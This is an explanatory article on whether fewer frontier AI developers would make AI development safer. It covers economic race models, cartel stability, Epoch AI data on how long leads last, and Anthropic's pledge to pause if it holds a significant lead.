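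In Fudenberg and Koh's model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), even two firms can race forever under some conditions. An extra developer can also make things safer if it is careful enough. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that a cautious public entrant can improve welfare in some circumstances. UChicago Harris describes this entrant as a government-sponsored project that puts safety ahead of speed and encourages private firms to be more cautious. Their model is therefore an argument only against adding more firms that want to win.

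### How much risk a developer accepts to save a month

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models the pressure to race with illustrative numbers. The model covers a takeoff period, from an AI that can automate machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses how much of its computing power to use for making AI more capable, but always uses 5 percent for safety research. Racing in this model therefore means going too fast for safety knowledge to keep up. Less safety knowledge means a higher hazard, which is the rate at which a catastrophe occurs if none has occurred yet. A catastrophe at one developer destroys every developer's future profits.

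Gan asks how much hazard a month's delay must remove before a developer will accept the delay. He calls this amount the hurdle, and a higher hurdle means a faster race. With *N* developers it is

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

Here *r* is the monthly rate at which developers discount later profits. The contest sensitivity, κ, is how strongly a month's head start improves a developer's odds of winning a commercial prize, which is a fraction π of the industry's value at the end of the takeoff period.

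The formula has two parts because developers have two reasons to race:

- **Shared hazard.** With *N* developers, each causes only 1/*N* of the total hazard. By slowing down alone, it removes only 1/*N* of the hazard that everyone would remove by slowing down together. It therefore demands *N* times as much safety from each month of delay, which turns *r* into *Nr*.
- **The contest.** A developer that arrives a month earlier takes some of the chance of winning from its *N* − 1 rivals. This adds κ(*N* − 1)π.

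With three developers, Gan sets *r* at 0.25 percent, κ at 7.5 percent and π at one half. The hurdle is then 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percent a month, and the contest accounts for 7.5 points of it. Under a common rule that sets one speed, no developer can gain on a rival and all the hazard counts, so the hurdle is only *r*, or 0.25 percent a month. With two or four developers, π changes as well, because each developer adds some value to the industry.

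| Case | Hurdle per month | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers racing | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three developers racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four developers racing | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three developers under a common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The fourth developer adds less risk than the third because nobody can spend more than 95 percent on capability. If *N* is 1, the formula gives a hurdle of *r*, the same as under the common rule, so a lone developer would go as slowly as three developers bound by the rule. In this model, a government that could enforce a common speed would gain nothing by also reducing the number of developers.

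A less valuable head start also slows the race. Halving κ lowers the risk with three developers to 49 percent, slightly below the 53 percent with two developers and the original κ. Removing the contest lowers the risk to 12 percent.

### How far to trust the percentages

Gan assumed the inputs to this calculation. The 75 percent risk for three developers comes from the AI Futures Project's worked example, and he chose κ so that three racing developers would spend half their computing power on capability. The model uses these inputs to calculate what happens with two or four developers, but its results are not evidence for the 75 percent. When Gan starts from 25 percent instead, the common rule lowers the risk to about 4 percent. The race is still riskier than the common rule, but by 21 percentage points instead of 69.

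Gan's main calculation also divides a fixed total hazard among the developers, so four developers are no more dangerous than two if they all move at the same speed. This isolates the effect of rivalry but leaves out the extra chance of disaster each new developer brings. He therefore tries a second method, in which each developer adds the same hazard however many there are.

With this second method, a developer does not necessarily speed up when rivals join. By Gan's formula, the hurdle is about 7.5 percent with two developers, 8.3 percent with three, 8.0 percent with four and 7.5 percent with five. A developer with four rivals has a poor chance of winning, so a month's head start is worth less to it. The total risk still rises with each developer Gan adds, up to five, because each brings its own hazard. He notes that this is a numerical result and might not hold for other inputs.

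Gan assumes that each developer has the same computing power however many developers there are, while Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed total among them. Both find that danger rises with the number of firms, so the result holds whether or not the remaining firms gain the resources of one that leaves. Both models also assume a large reward for being first, and the result depends on that assumption.

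### Ending the race by publishing everything

Gan also describes a way to end the race without removing any developers. If every developer immediately published all its capability findings, they would all work from the same knowledge and reach each milestone together, so none could gain a head start. Each developer's research would also speed up all the others, so each developer would have to consider all the hazard its research adds. Both reasons to race would disappear, and the developers would slow to the same pace as under the common rule.

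This is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that teams are safer when they know less about one another's capabilities. A team that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to hurry, but a team that receives all of the rival's findings has nothing left to catch up on.

Real publication would fall well short of this ideal. Gan points out that a developer that publishes late keeps a head start, that it could keep some research private, and that foreign rivals could read whatever it published. He models only the danger of AI escaping human control, so he leaves out the risk that criminals and terrorists might use the findings. Someone who worries mainly about misuse could reasonably prefer the race.

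### Competing to be safer

Competition does not always make products more dangerous. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can all change the outcome. Firms in many markets compete partly on safety, and people who expect AI developers to do the same sometimes call such competition a race to the top.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, describe when the market gives firms a reason to invest in safety. Customers pay more for a safer product if they care about safety and can tell which product is safer. A firm that sells a dangerous product loses its reputation and may face lawsuits and stricter regulation. A firm that expects to be in business for a long time therefore has good reason to invest in safety. Rivals can strengthen that reason, because unhappy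 customers can switch to another firm.

The authors, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, doubted that these incentives would be strong enough for AI. Customers cannot easily judge a complex model's safety, and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it. They gave the example of Volkswagen's 2018 recall of more than 8,000 vehicles over a possible brake fault that could have endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as Volkswagen's customers. A catastrophe would be a much more extreme case, because almost all the victims would be people who were not customers, and no customer would have seen one before.

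Askell and colleagues questioned whether being first is worth as much as the race models assume. A firm that enters later can copy the leader's research, learn from its mistakes and wait for clearer regulation. Some business scholars think these advantages often outweigh those of going first. If this is true of AI, developers have less reason to sacrifice safety for speed, however many rivals they have. Askell and colleagues therefore presented their paper as an analysis of pessimistic scenarios.

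*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models firms that buy access to an AI model and build products with it. In one example, the firms are travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. A chatbot that gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking costs its agency money, so an agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs and can take business from its rivals. Competition generally leads these firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit.

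Tsoy's model is evidence for a race to the top, but mostly not at the frontier. In its main version, only one company supplies the underlying AI, and that company may invest too little in safety because its customers keep part of the benefit. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that developers can reduce with more training data. Competing firms can invest more in safety than would be best for the industry as a whole, but by his equations each agency invests less as the number of agencies grows, because it sells less and so gains less from a safer chatbot.

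CNAS (2026), a think tank in Washington, expects demand for safety and security to differ between four markets for AI, which are businesses, consumers, governments and developers' own internal use. A race to the top is least likely in internal use. If a developer keeps its best model to itself and uses it to build the next one, no customer can reject that model for being unsafe.

Rivals can also expose each other's mistakes, as Anthropic and OpenAI did when they tested each other's models in 2025. But one capable rival is enough for this, so it is a stronger argument against monopoly than for having many developers. Rivals also usually can't test a model before its release, when a race would put the most pressure on safety work.

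### People and language models in experimental races

Experiments can test whether people react to rivals as the race models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired up participants, who chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. Safe development moved a player forward one step, while unsafe development moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. A player who won or tied risked a setback, and the risk grew with the share of unsafe choices that player had made, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

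The researchers planned to test whether people played more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and found no significant difference. They then looked for other patterns and found that players were much more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so. Players who were ahead tended to choose it less often and players who were behind more often, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses.

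The experiment supports the idea that people respond to a rival's recklessness. If developers behave like the players in it, more rivals could mean more unsafe choices to react to and more firms behind the leader. But every race had exactly two players, so the experiment doesn't show whether five rivals provoke more recklessness than one.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, varied the number of players but used language models in place of people. In races with three to five players, unsafe choices did not rise or fall steadily with the size of the group, and the pattern differed between models. They also found that a model could recall the rules well and still make mistakes in tracking the race or calculating its expected payoff. The researchers call their findings exploratory. Because some models made these mistakes, the results are a poor guide to how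 companies would behave.

### What developers have done

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside testers only days to check its newest models for dangers, where they had previously had months. People familiar with the tests blamed pressure to stay ahead of competitors. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it.

Rivalry might have this effect because a developer that delays a release for more tests risks losing customers to a less cautious one, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) uses a theoretical model to show how competition can leave developers with too few tests, so that they underestimate a danger or notice it late. Neither source establishes how many rivals it takes to create this pressure, and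 OpenAI might have shortened its tests just as much if Google had been its only competitor.

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, to say that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

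A single careless rival is enough to trigger such a clause, so this is another weakest-link problem, and each extra rival is another possible trigger. The careless rival does not have to be a leading developer if its system is dangerous enough. But the clause only describes what OpenAI might do, and is not evidence that OpenAI has weakened a safeguard because of a rival.

Developers have also copied good practices. Anthropic published its safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. This looks like competition to be safer, which requires at least two developers. But developers may have been responding to governments and outside experts as much as to Anthropic. Bova and colleagues note that METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had promoted such frameworks, and that more than a dozen companies promised at a 2024 AI summit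 in Seoul to write one.

None of these cases compares a market with many leading developers to a similar one with few. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already competing in 2023 and still are, so nobody has seen how two of them would behave if the third left. Over the same years their models became far more capable and their revenues grew, which raised both the danger and the value of being first. Either change could have altered how much testing a developer did, even with the same number of rivals.

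## A leader's margin over its rivals as time for safety work

Rivals put more pressure on a developer when they are close behind it. A developer that is six months ahead could in theory spend almost six months on safety and still finish first. Some people who favour few developers hope for a careful leader with enough time to do this. They rely on three premises:

- A leader can pause for as long as its lead without a rival overtaking it.
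- It will choose to pause.
- The safety work it does during the pause makes a catastrophe less likely.

All three premises are about the length of the lead, not the number of developers. A leader with ten followers a year behind it would have a year to spend on safety, while none of three evenly matched developers could pause for even a week without falling behind. Shutting down nine of the ten followers wouldn't give the leader any more time, because the tenth would still be a year behind. So people who want fewer developers for this reason also have to show that having fewer makes leads longer.

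### A race in which everyone knows who is ahead

Armstrong and colleagues studied leads in a version of their race model where all teams know each other's capabilities. As before, a team's score is its capability minus its safety level *s*, the highest score wins, and *e* is the enmity between teams. Δ is the top team's lead in capability over the second team.

If the top team chooses safety level *s*, the second team can win only by setting its own safety below *s* − Δ. It has two options:

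- **Overtake.** Its AI then works with a probability of almost *s* − Δ. It values its own success at 1, so overtaking is worth almost *s* − Δ.
- **Hold back.** The top team's AI works with probability *s*, and the second team values a rival's success at 1 − *e*. Holding back is worth *s*(1 − *e*).

Overtaking isn't worthwhile for the second team as long as *s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The top team therefore chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, the highest safety level that meets this condition. If Δ is at least *e*, the top team takes full precautions.

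The number of teams doesn't appear in this formula. Suppose three teams have capabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and *e* is 1. The lead is 0.2, so the risk of disaster is 80 percent. Closing the weakest team doesn't change the risk, while closing the second-strongest team raises the lead to 0.5 and lowers the risk to 50 percent. If the two weaker teams merged and reached a capability of 0.85, the lead would shrink to 0.05 and the risk would rise to 95 percent, even though there would be one fewer team.

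The average lead shrinks as the number of teams grows. With *n* teams, their random capabilities divide the range from 0 to μ into *n* + 1 pieces with the same average length. The lead is one of those pieces, so its average length is μ/(*n* + 1). That is a third of μ with two teams, a quarter with three and a sixth with five. If μ is no more than *e*, the average risk is 1 − μ/(*e*(*n* + 1)). When μ and *e* are both 1, the average risk is 67 percent with two teams, 75 percent with three and 83 percent with five.

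When capabilities are public, extra teams raise the risk even if capability matters much more than cutting corners. If *e* is 0.5 and μ is 6, the risk is about 8 percent with two teams and 19 percent with five. The winner cuts corners whenever another team is close behind, which is more likely with more teams. In the same race with private capabilities, extra teams lower the risk, because the winner cuts corners only if every team is weak.

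But the average lead shrinks in this way only because the model draws each team's capability independently. Real developers can copy each other, which keeps them close together, and a leader can use its revenue to pull further ahead. The lead could therefore be smaller in an industry with two developers than in one with ten.

### How long leads last

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one capability score per model. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the first of 17 changes at the top by June 2026. The 17 models that took first place kept it for a median of about seven weeks, and none kept it for 100 days.

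The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* described this as the lead changing hands 17 times. But Epoch AI counted models, so some of the changes were between models from the same developer. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days, and then OpenAI's o1 led for another 98. OpenAI was therefore ahead for 194 days in a row, which suggests that a leading company sometimes has considerably more than seven weeks to spare.

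Epoch AI's scores also show how far behind other developers were in mid-2026. Each lag below is the time between a model's release and the release of the first model that scored at least as high.

| Developer and model | Release | Score | First model to score as high | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 161.0 | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 | 7 weeks |
| Meta, Muse Spark | April 2026 | 154.6 | OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | 4 months |
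| Alibaba, Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.2 | Google's Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 6 months |
| Z.ai, GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 152.7 | Google's Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 7 months |

Qwen3.7-Max scored highest of any Chinese model, so the best estimate of the gap between American and Chinese developers at that time is about six months. This estimate is rough because the uncertainty range for Qwen3.7-Max's score runs from about 151 to 160. GLM-5.2 was the best open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download. Epoch AI warns that developers can tune models to do well on benchmarks and sees some evidence of this among open-weight models, so their true lag may be longer than seven months.

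A pause by companies with closed models can keep the most capable models under careful developers' control only until open-weight models catch up. If all of those companies had stopped in April 2026 while open-weight developers continued at the same pace, anyone could have downloaded a model as capable as GPT-5.5 Pro by about the end of the year.

### Anthropic's promise to pause if it leads

Anthropic, a leading developer, has made a promise that depends on the size of its lead. Its 2023 safety framework required it to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models became more dangerous. The company replaced that promise on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now commits it to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. For now, "highly capable" means able to compress two years of AI progress,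 at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

Anthropic must delay if it has or is about to have such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead". The policy doesn't specify how many months count as significant.

In the other situation, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has, or nearly has, a highly capable model can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. Anthropic must then match those competitors' safety, and delay if it can't.

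A single careless competitor with a highly capable model would release Anthropic from both commitments. The number of competitors therefore matters, even though it does not appear in the policy. If each close competitor independently had an 80 percent chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all of them would meet it would be 64 percent with two competitors and 33 percent with five.

Anthropic's reason for the change was that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) agree that this is a real problem. They add that the old promise had an escape clause for when competitors lacked similar safeguards, and that they already doubted Anthropic would pause. But they see a downside to dropping the promise. A company that paused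 despite having no lead would show that it took the danger seriously, which might persuade others to act.

In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause in other cases too. The company now writes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that it would "strongly consider pausing" in such cases, which leaves the decision to Anthropic. The promise to pause when it leads is firmer, but Anthropic still judges whether it has a lead.

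### Whether a lead would become time for safety

In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, the leading team gains nothing from winning by a wide margin, so it spends as much of its lead as it can on precautions. A real company can charge more for a better AI model, so it has a reason to spend its lead on capability instead. For example, OpenAI already had the top AI model when it released o1, though it may also have done a lot of safety work in the 96 days before the release.

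A leader also has to know that it is ahead. In June 2026, the news site ProPakistani reported that Epoch AI had put Claude Fable 5 ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro, by 161 points to 160. Epoch AI's later figures put GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.3 points, and the uncertainty range for each model is more than 10 points wide. Unreleased models are even harder to compare. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. A company that is unsure could wrongly assume that a rival is close and skip a pause that its lead would have allowed.

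Rivals can shorten a lead by copying what the leader publishes or stealing its model weights. Forethought therefore treats the American lead over China as shorter to account for the chance of theft. If the lead is six months and there is a one-in-three chance that theft will eliminate it, the expected lead is four months.

Even a secure lead may be too short for some safety work. In October 2024, Anthropic said it was developing stronger safeguards against weapons-related misuse and theft of its models. It activated them seven months later, in May 2025. A leading model typically keeps its lead for far less time than that. Anthropic kept developing new models while it did this work, so a company that paused development might be faster.

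Studies of a model's dangers can also take longer than the model stays current. Anthropic (2026) supported a large laboratory trial to learn more about biological risks from its models. The results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it finished. A pause would let researchers finish testing one model before the company built the next.

For other problems, a company needs more than time. In a report that Anthropic cites, RAND judged that protection against the most capable state hackers is not currently possible and will probably require help from national security agencies. A company working alone might make little progress on such protection during a pause.

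The timing of a leader's pause may matter as much as its length. Forethought thinks safety work would be most valuable after human-level AI arrives but before superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A leader that used up its lead before that period would have less time for safety work during it.

### Merging American developers and the race with China

A merger can lengthen the lead by removing the closest rival. By Epoch AI's mid-2026 scores, if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had merged, their nearest rival would have been Meta, about four months behind. If all the American developers had merged, the nearest rival would have been Alibaba, about six months behind. Either lead would have been much longer than the seven weeks between OpenAI and Anthropic, even if the merged developer had worked no faster than OpenAI alone.

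Pooling American developers' computing power might increase the lead further, but China might respond. Suppose American developers would reach some dangerous capability in 24 months and Chinese developers in 30. If a merger cuts the American time to 18 months and China doesn't react, the lead grows from 6 months to 12. If China also pools its resources and needs only 22 months, the lead shrinks to 4 months and both countries reach the capability sooner, which leaves less total time for safety work.

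Forethought thinks China would likely respond to a merger of American AI developers by merging its own, and China might do so faster than the United States. China might also try to slow American development, for instance by blockading Taiwan, a major source of advanced chips. Forethought's best guess is that an American merger would intensify the race between the two countries, but it says this could be wrong if China lacks the computing power to keep up or if the American merger goes unusually smoothly.

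A merged project might also be less willing to use its lead for safety work. If the government had justified the merger as a way to beat China, politicians might find it hard to defend a pause, even if the project had a longer lead than separate companies would have had. Separate companies could face the same pressure, but they wouldn't have been formed on a promise to beat China.

### Sharing discoveries with a rival that stops racing

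A leader could instead persuade its rivals to stop racing. In *The IAEA Solution*, a GovAI draft, Stafford and Trager (2022) model two states trying to develop transformative AI, a breakthrough that would give its owner a lasting advantage. In each period, a state can do research, which may produce a discovery but may also cause an accident that harms both states. Neither state knows how many discoveries the breakthrough will take.

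The states can avoid a race by agreeing that the one behind will stop its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the other state an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, both race from then on. While the deal holds, the leader is sure to reach the breakthrough first, and the other state gets technology that the leader has already tested. Both suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is doing research.

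Paying the other state to stop would be less reliable than sharing discoveries with it. If the leader paid in instalments, it could stop paying once it was too far ahead to catch, and the other state would foresee this and refuse. If it paid everything at once, the other state could take the money and keep racing. Sharing discoveries keeps the other state close enough to start racing again if the leader breaks its promise.

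Stafford and Trager found that a longer lead can make this deal harder to reach. When ordinary AI advances are valuable enough, the trailing state will keep doing research however small its chance of winning. The leader then shares only if it is worried about losing. In one example, the deal works when the leader is two discoveries ahead. If the leader is only one ahead, the trailing state prefers to race, and if it is three or more ahead, the leader prefers to race.

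This deal resembles the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that gave up nuclear weapons received help with civilian nuclear power. Stafford and Trager count about 40 countries that could build nuclear weapons and only nine that have. They acknowledge that alliances also contributed to the low number, and that critics think the civilian help spread weapons technology.

The leader in this model doesn't pause and can't choose to spend more on safety. The deal makes the world safer by leaving only one state that could cause accidents, though Stafford and Trager expect it would also reduce the pressure to cut corners. They model only two states, so their results don't show whether a leader could make the same deal with ten followers. One follower that refused to stop could still threaten the leader, and the others might then see less reason to stay out of the race.

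## Whether a few developers can agree to hold back

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He said he thought so. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement to slow down is very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) open *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and ask why such an agreement should be hard to get.

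If all the leading developers slowed down together, none would need a lead to do it safely. People who favour having few developers expect that two or three firms could make and keep an agreement to slow down, but ten could not. Economists have long studied the same question about cartels, groups of firms that agree to limit competition, usually to keep prices high.

### Why small cartels hold together better

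No court will enforce a cartel's agreement, so each member keeps to it only while that is more profitable than cheating. Suppose *n* identical firms sell the same product and split a monopoly profit *M* equally each period. Any firm can cheat by charging slightly less than the rest, and win every customer and all of *M* for one period. The others then go back to competing on price, and everyone's profit falls to zero permanently. Let δ be the value today of a dollar of profit next period, which is close to 1 for a patient firm.

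- **Keeping the agreement** brings *M*/*n* in every period. Added up and discounted, this is worth *M*/(*n*(1 − δ)).
- **Cheating** brings *M* now and nothing later.

Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating when *M*/(*n*(1 − δ)) ≥ *M*, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*. The threshold is 0.5 for two firms, 0.67 for three and 0.8 for five. A firm that cheats gains *M* whatever the size of the cartel, but the share it gives up is smaller in a larger cartel, so a larger cartel needs more patient members.

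Secret cheating makes the condition stricter. If the other firms notice only after *L* periods, the cheating firm collects *M* in each of those periods, and the condition becomes δ^*L* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*. If δ is 0.95, two firms could keep an agreement even if cheating went unnoticed for up to 13 periods, compared with 7 periods for three firms and 4 for five.

### Cartels in the laboratory and in practice

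Economists can test how the number of firms affects collusion by paying people to play the part of firms. In most of these experiments, the players choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. If the price falls in a straight line and each unit costs the same to make, a perfect cartel produces half as much as a fully competitive market. If *n* firms each choose the most profitable output given what the others produce, their total is *n*/(*n* + 1) of the competitive amount, or two thirds with two firms and five sixths with five. Economists call this the Cournot outcome, and total output below it is a sign of collusion.

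*Two are Few and Four are Many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2004) reviewed earlier experiments of this type and reported new ones with two to five firms under the same conditions. There was some collusion with two firms, while three firms tended to produce the Cournot amount. Groups of four or five firms never colluded, and some came close to full competition.

Later experiments mostly had similar results. According to the summary in *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*, one team replicated the difference between two firms and four, and another found more collusion as the number of firms fell from six to four and from four to two. A comparison of two firms with three also found more collusion with two, but the difference was not statistically significant when the players were managers.

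Four firms do not seem to learn to collude with practice either. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth ran markets for 1,200 periods, long enough for pairs of firms to gradually start colluding. None of their four-firm markets became permanently collusive, and average output stayed above the Cournot amount throughout.

Three companies are at the AI frontier in late 2026, which is about the number at which collusion fades in these experiments. But the results for six, four and two firms, and the comparison of two firms with three, come from versions in which the players could not communicate. The heads of AI companies can talk to one another, so three of them may be better able to agree to hold back than these results suggest.

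*What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviews studies of real cartels. The studies don't clearly show whether cartels with fewer members last longer, partly because researchers mostly see the cartels that the authorities caught. Cartels lasted about five years on average, but many collapsed within a year or so and others survived for more than a decade. Cheating ended some of them, but the larger problems were new firms entering the market and members failing to adjust their agreement when conditions changed.

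Even if the three leading developers kept an agreement to hold back, Meta or Alibaba could catch up within months. Any limit the three set on training would also need frequent revision, because a computing budget that produces a harmless model one year may produce a dangerous one the next.

### Where AI restraint differs from price fixing

A price cartel can punish a cheat because the market is still there afterwards. A developer that breaks an agreement might win a lasting advantage, which would weaken the punishment. If a cheat in the cartel formula still earned its old share *M*/*n* in every period after the others found out, it would lose nothing by cheating, and no value of δ would sustain the agreement, even with two firms.

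Breaches are also harder to detect than in a cartel. A firm that undercuts a cartel has to offer its lower price to customers, so rivals soon hear of it, but a developer can train a model for months without telling anyone.

The risk of disaster, by contrast, makes an agreement easier to keep, because a disaster would hurt the cheat along with everyone else. Suppose a breach has a 25 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that wipes out all profits before the cheat collects any. Cheating is then worth only 0.75*M*, and the threshold for three firms falls from 0.67 to 0.56. This helps only if the firm tempted to cheat believes the danger is real.

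In *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, Kapelko (2026) argues that a small group of developers has some of the advantages of a close-knit trade such as New York's diamond dealers. Members can spot breaches more easily, and they have more to lose from exclusion because they expect to deal with each other again. But even a small group still has to negotiate and check each deal. Kapelko also warns that cooperation can make things worse, because developers who pool chips and data to build better models reach dangerous capabilities sooner. He therefore proposes a fee on each such deal to pay for safety research.

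### How far two firms go if each can see the other stop

The cartel formula leaves out the shared danger, so Fudenberg and Koh built a model that centers on it. In their model, two firms develop a technology at the same constant speed. Each firm chooses when to stop and cannot restart. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Development creates a risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits, and this risk depends only on how advanced the leading firm is. Once both firms have stopped, the risk disappears and they keep earning from what they have built.

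A firm that keeps developing raises its future profits at some percentage rate, and risks losing all of them at the hazard rate. It therefore wants to continue while the first rate is higher than the second. Fudenberg and Koh use this comparison to set two limits on how far the technology goes:

- **The ceiling** is the point where the hazard catches up with the profit growth of a firm that is level with its rival and imagines that the rival is about to stand still.
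- **The floor** is the point where a monopolist would stop, meaning a firm whose rival never got started.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the technology always ends up between these limits. It does not pass the upper limit because, once both firms reach it, each can foresee that if it stops, the other will no longer find further development worth the hazard and will stop too. Either firm can therefore stop without fear of being left behind.

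In one of their examples, where firms compete by cutting costs, the floor is at 0.511 units of time and the ceiling at 0.588, so merging the two firms would change little. The gap can be much wider in another example, where firms compete for shares of a prize that grows with their technology. For one set of their inputs, the floor works out at about 1.9 and the ceiling at about 3.5. The chance that disaster has already struck is about 44 percent by the floor and 78 percent by the ceiling. Even the floor is dangerous, because the firms weigh the hazard only against their own profits and ignore the harm a disaster would do to everyone else.

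Fudenberg and Koh say that their argument for the ceiling extends to more than two firms. Each firm that stops knows that the others will see it stop and that each of them can reason the same way, down to the last firm left. However, the ceiling can be higher with more firms. In the second example, the same calculation gives a ceiling of 3.9 if three equal firms compete for the prize instead of two, and 4.3 if five do. The corresponding chances of disaster are 85 and 89 percent. If firms could observe each other perfectly, a larger group would still stop eventually, but it might go further first.

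### Slow news and low trust

The result depends on each firm learning immediately when the other stops. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that this news arrives after a random delay. The first firm to stop then falls behind while its rival, unaware, keeps developing and prolongs the risk of disaster. If the news is slow enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain, although outcomes in which both stop remain possible. If the news is fast, both firms do stop, but each prefers to stop second, so they continue past the ceiling for a time that shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay.

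Racing forever becomes an equilibrium when firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, and the threshold depends on the model's inputs. In the main numerical example, a race that never stops leads to disaster after 1 unit of time on average, but racing forever is an equilibrium only if news of a stop takes more than 15 units on average to arrive. Firms in this example are patient and a joint stop secures their profits permanently, so even a small chance that the rival will notice in time makes stopping worthwhile.

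Distrust does more damage. Suppose each firm thinks its rival might be of a type that never stops, whatever happens. There are then three cases:

- If trust is low, every equilibrium is a race to disaster.
- If trust is intermediate, both firms might stop at once or both might race forever. Neither will go first, but each will stop if it expects the other to stop at the same moment.
- If trust is high, a firm is willing to stop first, and the chance that two reasonable firms race forever falls quickly as trust rises.

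With the same inputs and an average delay of 2 units, trust counts as low when a firm puts the chance that its rival is reasonable below about 9 percent, and as high when it puts that chance above about 17 percent. These thresholds are easy to meet with two firms. But the hazard remains if even one developer never stops, so in a larger group every rival has to be reasonable. If each rival independently has a 50 percent chance of being reasonable, the chance that all of them are is 25 percent with two rivals and 6 percent with four. The thresholds would probably differ in a model with more firms, but the chance that every rival is reasonable would still fall quickly as the group grows.

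When trust is limited, faster news about whether a rival has stopped can make a joint stop harder. A firm that will soon find out what its rival has done can keep going and check before it stops. If both firms reason this way, a joint stop that would have worked with slower news fails. In the example, with trust of about 8 percent, this happens when the average delay is between about 0.6 and 2.3 units. Below about 0.6, news arrives fast enough for a firm to risk stopping first.

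The model also assumes that the danger ends when development stops. If existing AI systems stayed dangerous, stopping would not remove the hazard they already posed. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms would then hold back only to keep the hazard from growing, and that a high but steady hazard could prolong the race because firms would have less of a future to protect.

### Pacing instead of stopping

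Real developers can pause and start again, which *Racing to Ruin* rules out. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let two firms change speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a full race). Safety knowledge improves at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is danger only while the more advanced firm is above the level that safety knowledge can handle. The firms can race, or they can pace themselves by advancing together at speed *g*.

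Each unit of a firm's own capability raises its profit at rate α, and each unit of its rival's capability lowers it at rate β. A firm that slows from 1 to *g* gains 1 − *g* fewer units of capability per unit of time. Its profit then grows more slowly by (1 − *g*)α if it slows alone, but by only (1 − *g*)(α − β) if its rival slows as well. The outcome depends on how these two reductions in profit growth compare with the hazard of racing, which is a single average rate in the model. The last column of the table uses α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5.

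| Hazard of racing | Possible equilibria | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Racing only | Below 0.5 |
| Between the two costs | Racing or pacing | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Pacing only | Above 1 |

In the middle row, both firms would rather pace than race, but neither gains by slowing down against a rival that always races. Hassabis's and Amodei's remarks in January 2026 fit this case. An agreement could help here even without penalties, because it would lead each firm to expect the other to pace. In the top row, no agreement between the firms would last, since each would gain by breaking it. Faster safety progress and more patient firms both make pacing easier to sustain.

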